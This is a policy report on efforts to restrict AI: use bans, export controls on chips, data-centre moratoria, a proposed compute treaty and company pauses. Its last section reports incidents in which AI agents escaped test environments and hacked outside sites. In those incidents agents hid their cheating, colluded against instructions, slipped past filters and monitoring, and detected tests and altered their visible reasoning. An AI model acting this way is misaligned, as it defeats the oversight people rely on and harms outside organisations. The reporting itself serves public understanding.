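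The evidence on compliance is mixed. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco's police had asked other agencies to run at least five facial recognition searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. A police spokesman said these requests broke the city's rules, but the department faced no penalty. In Austin, Texas, which also had a ban, officers had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring police force. The Post found a more serious breach in New Orleans in 2025. For two years, a private network had been sending officers live alerts when its cameras detected a wanted person, although the city's new rules allowed police to search only for particular suspects in violent crimes.

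These were violations, and there may be others that nobody recorded. But New York's police, who had no ban, used facial recognition in at least 22,000 cases in about three years. New York has roughly ten times as many people as San Francisco, but that explains only a small part of the difference between its thousands of searches and San Francisco's five. The ban seems to have reduced police use of facial recognition in San Francisco to a small fraction of what it would otherwise have been.

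Banning an institution from using a tool is much easier than banning the tool itself. A city pays its police, approves their purchases, keeps records of what they do and can discipline them. Defence lawyers also have a reason to ask how the police identified their clients. To stop every resident from identifying strangers by their faces, a city would need to watch hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom it doesn't employ. But the easier ban protects people only from that institution. A resident of San Francisco may still walk past a shop's facial recognition camera, and the city's police could ask police in the next town to run a search.

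A company that supplies the tool from abroad is harder to control. Clearview AI, an American firm, collected billions of photographs from the web and sold police forces a search engine for faces. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, France, Greece and the Netherlands fined it a total of about €90 million for violating the GDPR. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, said the law did not apply to it. European authorities have had more success in stopping their own police forces from using Clearview's search engine.

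### Forbidden uses in the EU and elsewhere

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, extends the idea of banning a use to all 27 member states. Article 5 lists practices that nobody may carry out with AI, however good the software is. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited, among other things:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause significant harm
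- scoring people on their social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified or unrelated treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, as Clearview did
- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- using faces or other bodily data to deduce someone's race, religion, politics or sexual orientation.

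Article 5 also prohibits the police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, but with wide exceptions. A member state may let the police use it to search for missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find people suspected of certain serious crimes listed in the Act. Normally a court or an independent authority has to approve each use in advance, but in an emergency the police can start without approval and request it within 24 hours. The prohibition does not cover searches of recorded footage, which the Act regulates more lightly, or uses for national security, which the Act exempts entirely.

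These gaps matter because a ban is most useful when a government badly wants to break it. In March 2025 Hungary passed a law that let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended a forbidden Pride march. Lawyers and members of the European Parliament argued that this violated Article 5, since attending a march is not a serious crime. The government could answer that checking recorded images is not real-time identification. A huge crowd marched in Budapest that June anyway, and the police later said they would not punish the participants.

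Since August 2025, national authorities have been able to punish violations of Article 5 with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But many governments missed that month's deadline for naming those authorities, and the bans on police use depend on states enforcing the law against themselves. The practices Europeans have decided to forbid may therefore not all have stopped.

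Governments kept adding limits on particular uses of AI in 2026. When the EU revised the Act that summer, it postponed many of the duties on high-risk systems but kept the prohibitions. It also banned AI systems that make images of child sexual abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026. China's rules on chatbots that behave like human companions took effect on 15 July, and the South China Morning Post reported beforehand that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their customisable human-like agents. California adopted a law against letting AI alone decide to fire a worker, a year after its governor vetoed a broader bill.

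None of these measures removes the knowledge of how to build a system. A programmer in Shanghai can still write a companion chatbot, and an employer in Los Angeles can still buy software that ranks its staff. Three governments with very different political systems each decided that a technology their own companies could supply should not be used for a certain purpose. It is too early to know how well the new rules will work. The ban on sexual images will be the hardest to enforce because anyone can make them at home with an open-weight model. Rules on large employers are easier to enforce because employers leave records and their workers have a reason to complain.

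### Refusing alone and refusing together

People can also refuse AI without a law, a choice the theologian Brad East defends in *You Don't Have to Use AI*, published in The New Atlantis. He thinks many people use AI out of a vague sense of obligation, because enthusiasts keep telling them the future is already settled. Like Drago in his reply to the Mechanize essay, he points out that an inevitable future wouldn't need anyone's help. He also thinks people should adopt a technology more slowly the more disruptive it is expected to be.

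East takes his model from Bartleby, the clerk in Herman Melville's 1853 story who answers his employer's instructions with "I would prefer not to." On this model, people who refuse a technology don't have to explain why. East admits that refusal has drawbacks, and says that someone who turned down mobile phones in the 1980s would have missed a good deal. But he thinks that for some people, keeping their attention free of a smartphone would have been worth it.

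Two scientists, Cristopher Moore and C. Brandon Ogbunu, disagree in Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer*. They share many of the critics' worries but think that people who avoid AI altogether lose the knowledge they would need to influence it. They compare refusal to abstinence-only sex education, which has failed to reduce teenage pregnancy. Telling poorer communities to stay away from AI would widen the gap between them and privileged students, who already use it to learn languages and write college essays. Moore and Ogbunu want public experts who can test these systems and help communities decide "when, where, how, and if" to use them.

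The two sides disagree mainly about whether understanding AI requires using it. East says nobody has to drive a car to see its exhaust. He is right about some harms, such as a data centre's demand for electricity or a chatbot's effect on a classroom. But to show that a hiring program rejects women unfairly, someone has to run it many times. A society needs some people who study AI closely, and it can have them even if many others never use it.

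Moore and Ogbunu's comparison with abstinence is also a stronger argument against demanding that everybody give up AI than against one person's decision not to use it. They are surely right that nobody can stop billions of people from using something cheap and convenient. But they don't claim that East would be harmed by not using AI, and their proposal would allow communities to decide against AI in some settings.

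East's argument is weaker for people who answer to a boss. The pressure he describes is mostly psychological, and a writer or a retired person can ignore it. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, said in 2025 that he had fired engineers who, without a good excuse, hadn't started using AI programming tools after he told them to. The same year, Ohio State University announced that it would teach every new undergraduate to use AI in their field. Melville's story is also less encouraging for employees than East's use of it suggests. Bartleby's employer eventually abandons him, and he dies in prison, where he refuses to eat.

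People who refuse to use AI also lose more as others adopt it. Suppose a teacher gives the top marks to the best five essays in a class of thirty. If nobody uses AI, a student who writes her own essay competes on equal terms. If the other 29 use it and their essays improve, she may lose her place in the top five even though her writing is no worse. She might then start using AI even if everyone in the class, including her, would rather that nobody did. If she did, all thirty students would have chosen AI, and counting users would badly misrepresent what they wanted.

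Social media provides good evidence of such a trap. In 2023 the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and three colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks. On average, the students wanted about $59 if everyone else stayed, but they would have paid $28 to have all the students at their university, themselves included, leave together. They used TikTok largely because others did, and they would have been happier without it.

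People probably feel less pressure to use AI just because others do than they feel with TikTok, since a chatbot is useful even to someone whose friends don't use it. Many people would keep using AI even if they could all agree to stop. The pressure is strongest where people compete for a fixed number of top grades, jobs or promotions, and where schools or employers raise their expectations to match what AI users can do. In those settings, a person who refuses AI alone changes almost nothing except their own chances, so people who want a real choice have to make it together.

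People can also agree to limit a technology without a national law. In the American scheme Wait Until 8th, parents promise not to give their child a smartphone before the eighth grade, and the promise takes effect only when ten families in the same grade have signed. Companies can also decide for everyone who works for them. Moore and Ogbunu cite Jim Lee, the president of DC Comics, who promised in 2025 that DC would never support AI-generated stories or art as long as he and his colleague Anne DePies were in charge. DC's artists therefore don't have to compete with one another in using AI, at least while Lee and DePies run the company.

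Hollywood's screenwriters won a more durable protection in 2023 after a strike of almost five months. Under their union's contract, a studio may not require a writer to use AI, but a writer may use it if the studio agrees. Writers who decline must still compete with colleagues who may use AI to turn out more scripts. A school that makes students write their essays by hand in class removes that competitive pressure too, but only by taking the choice away from students who wanted to use AI.

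## Controls on chips and data centres

Bans on particular uses of AI apply after a system is built, but governments can also act earlier by controlling the chips and data centres needed to build it. Advanced chips come from a handful of factories, and data centres need a site and a power supply, so whoever controls these inputs may be able to decide who trains large models and how large those models get. The United States has tried to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and American towns and states have tried to restrict data centres within their borders. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, has drafted an agreement to control chips and data centres worldwide.

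### Which inputs are chokepoints

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can make most AI chips. TSMC needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Two or three companies dominate that market, and the main suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

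ASML is probably the hardest of these companies to replace, because its engineers and suppliers spent decades learning to build its machines, and much of what they know is tacit. Nvidia is easier to replace because Google and the Chinese company Huawei also design AI chips, though they too need a factory to make them.

A shortage of electricity can delay a data centre by years, but electricity is not a chokepoint, because thousands of utilities and generator makers supply it and no small group of them could refuse every customer. China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

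Cutting off a buyer works slowly because the chips it already has keep running. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, while a chip factory can keep producing for much longer, so they propose stricter limits on selling manufacturing equipment than on selling chips.

### American controls on China

The United States doesn't own most of this supply chain, but nearly every company in it uses American technology. American law lets the government restrict some foreign goods made with that technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules.

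In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring companies to hold a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022) adds that the rules barred Americans, wherever they lived, from supporting certain Chinese chip factories without permission.

The original rule covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept most of the speed of its best chip but had slower connections. A year later BIS closed this gap. It dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance density to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips instead, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). By then Chinese companies had bought large numbers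 of H800s, and DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 of them. V3 is therefore evidence of both a gap in the early controls and DeepSeek's skill.

In December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 organisations to its list of restricted buyers (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the export of some models' weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

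American policy on selling chips directly to China then changed several times. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rule. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and commitments. In July the government agreed to grant licences. In January 2026 President Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. BIS had presumed that it would refuse such sales, but now considers each application. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, and Nvidia may send China no more than half as much H200 computing power as it sells to American customers.

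The controls have also become part of trade negotiations. After talks with China, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by companies already under restriction (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). A government that controls a chokepoint can stop sales, but it may choose not to if it wants something else more.

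### Rented chips and smuggled chips

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them. The 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not clearly cover a foreign data centre that kept the chips and sold their computing power to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand then rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. He compared this to Meta's entire capacity at the start of 2024.

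BIS restricted this trade in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it gives a company from China, or another country under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if the owner starts renting them to such a company (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists new licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

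Under the limit, a company with 750 H100s could still carry out as much computation as DeepSeek needed for R1. This would take two to five months, depending on how efficiently the company used the chips. It could not come close to the amount of computation used in the largest American training runs.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over the practice. BIS now says that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, although some data centres did it openly.

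Other buyers allegedly evaded the controls. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that grew out of a Chinese gaming firm, had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips and allegedly let Chinese companies use them or sent them on to China (summarised in Shilov, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*). Megaspeed says there is no evidence that it shipped chips to China illegally, and AP reports that the company has promised to cooperate with American investigators.

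CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central estimate. These figures are very uncertain, but even 140,000 chips would be enough for several large training clusters if the buyers could bring them together. Smuggling weakens the controls but doesn't make them useless, because smuggled chips are likely to be more expensive and harder to repair.

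### How far the controls slowed China

American officials and Nvidia disagree about whether export controls have held China back. In a December 2024 press release announcing new rules, BIS claimed that earlier controls had "hindered" China's ability to produce advanced chips and AI. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, called the controls a failure. In TRT Global's *Kontrol ekspor AS atas chip AI ke China adalah 'kegagalan'*, an Indonesian report from May 2025, he is quoted as saying that they had given Chinese chipmakers energy and government support, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in about four years. In November 2025 he described China as "nanoseconds behind" the United States in AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt committee slams Nvidia over shared campus with banned Huawei affiliate* (2025). BIS was defending its own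 policy, and Huang wanted to sell chips to China.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. This is the whole gap between the two countries, and the chip controls may have caused only part of it. To isolate the effect of the controls, a researcher would need to know how Chinese developers would have done with all the chips they wanted.

There is good evidence that the chip shortage was real. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions.

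The shortage seems to have affected Chinese models less than Chinese data centres. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute should need about two years to match a given model. The actual lag is much shorter. The best Chinese developers probably have more than a tenth of their rivals' compute and also make up for the shortage by renting chips, distilling American models and reusing published ideas.

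Huang's view that the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking is plausible. A Chinese company that could buy from Nvidia had little reason to put up with Huawei's weaker chips and unfamiliar software, and the ban gave Huawei a captive market. But China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022 to depend less on foreign suppliers, so some of this growth would have happened anyway. The ban on equipment also holds back Chinese chipmaking. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, so Chinese factories have to make advanced chips with older machines, which is slower and produces more defective chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but that it had not yet made a working chip.

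Both views can therefore be right about different periods. The controls probably gave the United States a few years with far more computing power than China, but they also gave China a stronger reason to catch up. Whether this was worth it depends on what Americans did with the time. If they only built larger models faster, the controls helped them race but did not slow AI as a whole.

### Places that refuse data centres

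American towns and counties have a different kind of power over AI's physical inputs, because a company can't build a data centre without local permission. In 2026 they used it much more often. In an audit, SemiAnalysis counted more than 300 local moratoria on construction that had taken effect by October, including some that had ended. A tracker from the National League of Cities listed only 76 local governments in August, including some whose attempts had failed, but Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans* (2026) says the tracker was incomplete. It identified just three permanent bans. Most places stopped accepting applications for a few months or a year while they wrote new rules.

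By 4 November, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres, and 46 of the results favoured tighter controls (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Six days after the midterm elections, the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, unanimously extended its moratorium to June 2027. Citizens had far more say in these decisions than in any of the export rules.

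States have been more cautious. By March 2026, lawmakers in at least 11 states had introduced bills to temporarily ban data centres, but none had become law, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). New York's legislature then approved a one-year halt to permits for data centres drawing more than 20 megawatts. Instead of signing the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower order on 14 July that created the first statewide moratorium, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026).

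In August, Texas paused approvals for new data centres to connect to its grid. Such a pause doesn't affect data centres that are already connected, and a developer who can generate power on site may not need the grid.

The local moratoria have stopped very little so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports on SemiAnalysis's project-by-project review. Companies planned about 21 gigawatts of data centres in places with moratoria, but only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027. Most moratoria applied to the wrong site, came after the developer had its permit, or would end before the developer needed one.

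The audit leaves out a pause by Texas's environmental agency, so the national total may be higher. It also can't include projects that nobody proposed because a town had already ruled them out. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, reports that governments increasingly act before a developer arrives, so the second omission may become more important.

Some refusals also failed under legal pressure. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a proposed ban after a state senator threatened legal action and told them they had no authority to impose one. Developers have sued elsewhere, and several places have withdrawn or replaced their moratoria.

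Opponents of the moratoria say that blocked projects move elsewhere. Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* quotes two North Carolina legislators who argued that if their state didn't build data centres, Virginia or a foreign country would. Rania Masri, an environmental campaigner, replied that the spread of local moratoria shows that data centres aren't inevitable. Nobody seems to have counted how many projects moved, and SemiAnalysis's figures suggest that most neither moved nor stopped.

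Even if every blocked project did move, the refusals could still give residents what they want. Residents mostly object to noise, higher electricity bills and water use, and a data centre in the next state causes them less of this trouble. But moving a data centre from Virginia to North Carolina doesn't change the model trained in it, so limiting AI itself would require a rule that covers every place a company could go. Senator Sanders proposed a rule covering the whole United States in March 2026, with a bill to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws against AI's dangers.

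### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, want to extend such limits to the whole world. They think superintelligence could cause human extinction and want to prevent anyone from building it until people know how to do so safely, which might take decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide limit on training compute, but the MIRI draft explains in more detail how governments could enforce one.

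It sorts training runs by the computation they use:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must hand over their code and data for review and use only approved methods. Inspectors from the United States and China must both agree before the run starts.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
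- For models that already exist, the limit on further training is 10²³ FLOP.

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the maximum computation allowed, and training GPT-4 took about twenty times. People could still use both models, because the draft restricts making new models but not using existing ones. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and they expect better methods to let developers get more from the same computation.

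The draft would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that its government has declared to an international body. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Companies could keep their data centres but would have to accept monitoring.

Inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factory to the declared facility where it is installed. There, they could use cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it truthfully. They could also require slow cables between chips. With today's methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so chips connected this way could run finished models but do little else. The United States and China would also use their own intelligence services to verify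 compliance, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

Hidden chips are harder to find in smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. The limit they propose is 16 chips, well below 100.

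The draft allows up to 20 inspections of suspected sites a year in each country, at 24 hours' notice. But every member of an executive council must agree to an inspection, and the council would at first consist of only the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The other would treat a veto as a warning and could respond with sanctions or by leaving the agreement, but it could not inspect the site.

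### Why the limit would have to keep falling

The main difficulty with any fixed limit is that algorithmic efficiency keeps improving. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of threefold improvement every year, at which rate a limit that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁴ / 3ᵗ after t years to keep blocking the same capability.

We can see who the limit would affect by using their assumption that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and by assuming that each chip rents for $2 an hour.

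| Years from the start | Limit needed (FLOP) | H100s that reach it in 30 days | Time on 16 H100s | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 390 | 2 years | $560,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 130 | 8 months | $190,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 43 | 81 days | $62,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 14 | 27 days | $21,000 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 5 | 9 days | $6,900 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 2 | 3 days | $2,300 |

At the start, anyone who wanted to break the limit within a month would need hundreds of chips. Five years later they would need two, and the run would be so small that the original agreement wouldn't require them to report it. The limit on unsupervised clusters would have to fall just as fast, from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. Inspectors who started with a few hundred large data centres would eventually have to monitor small firms, university departments and people at home. Scher and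 colleagues say that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

This calculation could be too pessimistic. Some efficiency gains come from experiments on large clusters, which the agreement would stop, and methods that help a huge model may do little for a small one. But efficiency could also improve faster, and if it grew sixfold a year, the limit would have to fall to about 10²⁰ FLOP after five years.

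It also matters which capability the limit is meant to block. Many models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP already exist, and some are free to download, so there is little point in repeatedly lowering the limit to block what they can do. But suppose a seriously dangerous system would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. A limit of 10²⁴ could then stay fixed and still keep that system out of reach for about six years if training efficiency tripled each year, or almost four if it grew sixfold each year. Nobody knows, though, whether such a system would take 10²⁷ FLOP or far less.

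### Restricting research, or using the time

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research to try to keep the limit from falling. Their draft forbids designing better AI chips and doing work that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. It allows research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease.

Such a ban would have to be very effective. Efficiency could improve by only about 15 percent a year if a 16-chip cluster were still to need a full year, five years later, to reach the equivalent of the original limit. One good idea could produce that much improvement by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of seven, equivalent to two ordinary years of progress.

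Scher and colleagues think a research ban could be enforced because few people do the work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Governments could interview them and keep track of where they work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach without anyone noticing. Fewer people would probably try if they couldn't publish, raise money or hire staff, so a ban could slow research a lot without ending it.

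A shorter halt would avoid much of this difficulty. After two years at the usual rate of progress, someone would still need more than 40 chips to reach the lowered limit within a month. Governments could let the limit lapse before they had to enforce it in people's homes, if they had used the time to make AI safer or to prepare for its effects. Scher and colleagues agree that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be long enough to solve the technical problems. They also think some dangers, such as engineered viruses, may be too hard to defend against however long people prepare.

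The draft would also give governments a great deal of power over researchers and computer owners. It forbids teaching or publishing prohibited research as well as carrying it out, and it would place American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. A government could use the same powers against its critics, for example by calling inconvenient research dangerous. The United States and China could each veto changes to the rules. Other countries would have to obey the rules but would have no vote on the council unless its members admitted them.

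Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarianism, but they think the current course is worse because a private company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave between one and ten people with unmatched power. This is a strong reply for anyone who thinks superintelligence is close, but people who think it is distant or impossible would get very little in return for accepting the surveillance.

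Governments could reduce the intrusion by monitoring only clusters of thousands of chips, which are easier to find and belong mostly to large companies. This would leave universities, small firms and individuals alone. But the rule would also stop working sooner, because a developer could keep its cluster just below the limit and wait for more efficient methods.

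## Attempts to slow AI, 2023 to 2026

Export controls and local moratoria are meant to slow AI by denying developers chips or building sites. Developers who already have both can also choose to hold back. Since 2023 scientists, politicians and campaigners have repeatedly asked them to, and in 2026 two leading companies held back for a few weeks at a time.

### Two open letters

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It lists 31,810 signatures. The signatories called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and imposed by governments if the labs refused. Fortune (2023) noted that they did not explain how anyone would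 verify it.

No leading developer agreed to the six-month pause. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so a pause might not have disrupted his company's work much, but he didn't commit to one. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter calling for the pause, launched his own AI company, xAI, in July, before the proposed six months were over.

The letter had more effect on what powerful people were willing to discuss. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, but their companies went on training larger models.

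In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much shorter statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely and controllably. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and the right. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the statement called for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

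The 2025 statement asked for more than the 2023 letter, but companies could ignore it more easily. The letter named an existing model as the limit, so a company that trained a stronger one was plainly refusing the request. The statement set no such limit, so any developer could reply that its next model was not superintelligence. It also did not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

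### Promises to stop under certain conditions

Companies that would not pause in 2023 promised to pause later if their models became too dangerous. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, lists three of these promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outpaced its safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI said it would "halt further development" in such a case, and Meta said it would "stop development".

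These promises require nothing of a company until the danger arrives, and the company itself decides whether it has arrived. They are also hard to keep if a competitor carries on. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its rivals. Rodriguez (2026), in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework already allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

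A reasonable argument for such clauses is that a company that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful one. But the clauses make the promise weakest when the race is closest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a company that promises to pause only when it is far ahead will rarely have to pause.

Anthropic nevertheless held back twice later that year, although it had no obvious lead. Withdrawing the pledge had removed an obligation to stop, but the company could still choose to do so.

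### The pauses of 2026

Another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July 2026. The same month, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

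Both companies held back some of their work over the next few months. Training an AI model includes pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Company and date | What stopped | Length | Trigger | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Security and alignment concerns after the Hugging Face attack | Training resumed, and GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September |
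| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Followed the three break-ins | Anthropic kept releasing models, including Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Less than two weeks | A research model gained limited internet access | Training resumed on 1 October, with internet access blocked |
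| OpenAI, October | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved the release | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January | No particular incident, according to Anthropic | The delay was still running in early December |

"Alignment" in the table means getting a model to behave as people intend. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that OpenAI gave both security and alignment as reasons for slowing down in August. Rodriguez emphasises a different cause, OpenAI's discovery that Astra was extremely good at hacking.

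The August pause gave OpenAI time for more tests, but they didn't settle whether Astra was safe. Rodriguez says that Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of safety if the model can detect the test. By her account, the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

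During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites use, so the exercise also helped people outside the company. But two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, said in October that an earlier review had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, and the evaluators said they had not verified this.

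Accounts of what caused the September pause also differ. OpenAI's report attributed it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent got past a filter and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. Both may have contributed.

OpenAI had just delayed its largest planned training run when Sanders's office claimed on 3 September that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up their promises, so the claim was too harsh. But customers could use the existing models throughout, and OpenAI and Anthropic each decided when to start again, without shared terms. The biologists who halted their work together in 1974 waited for a conference to set the terms for resuming it.

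### From pausing to pacing

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, coordination within the industry and with governments, and international cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do so too. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the essay.

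Two weeks later, on 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It covers how companies supervise themselves and does not limit how fast they train models.

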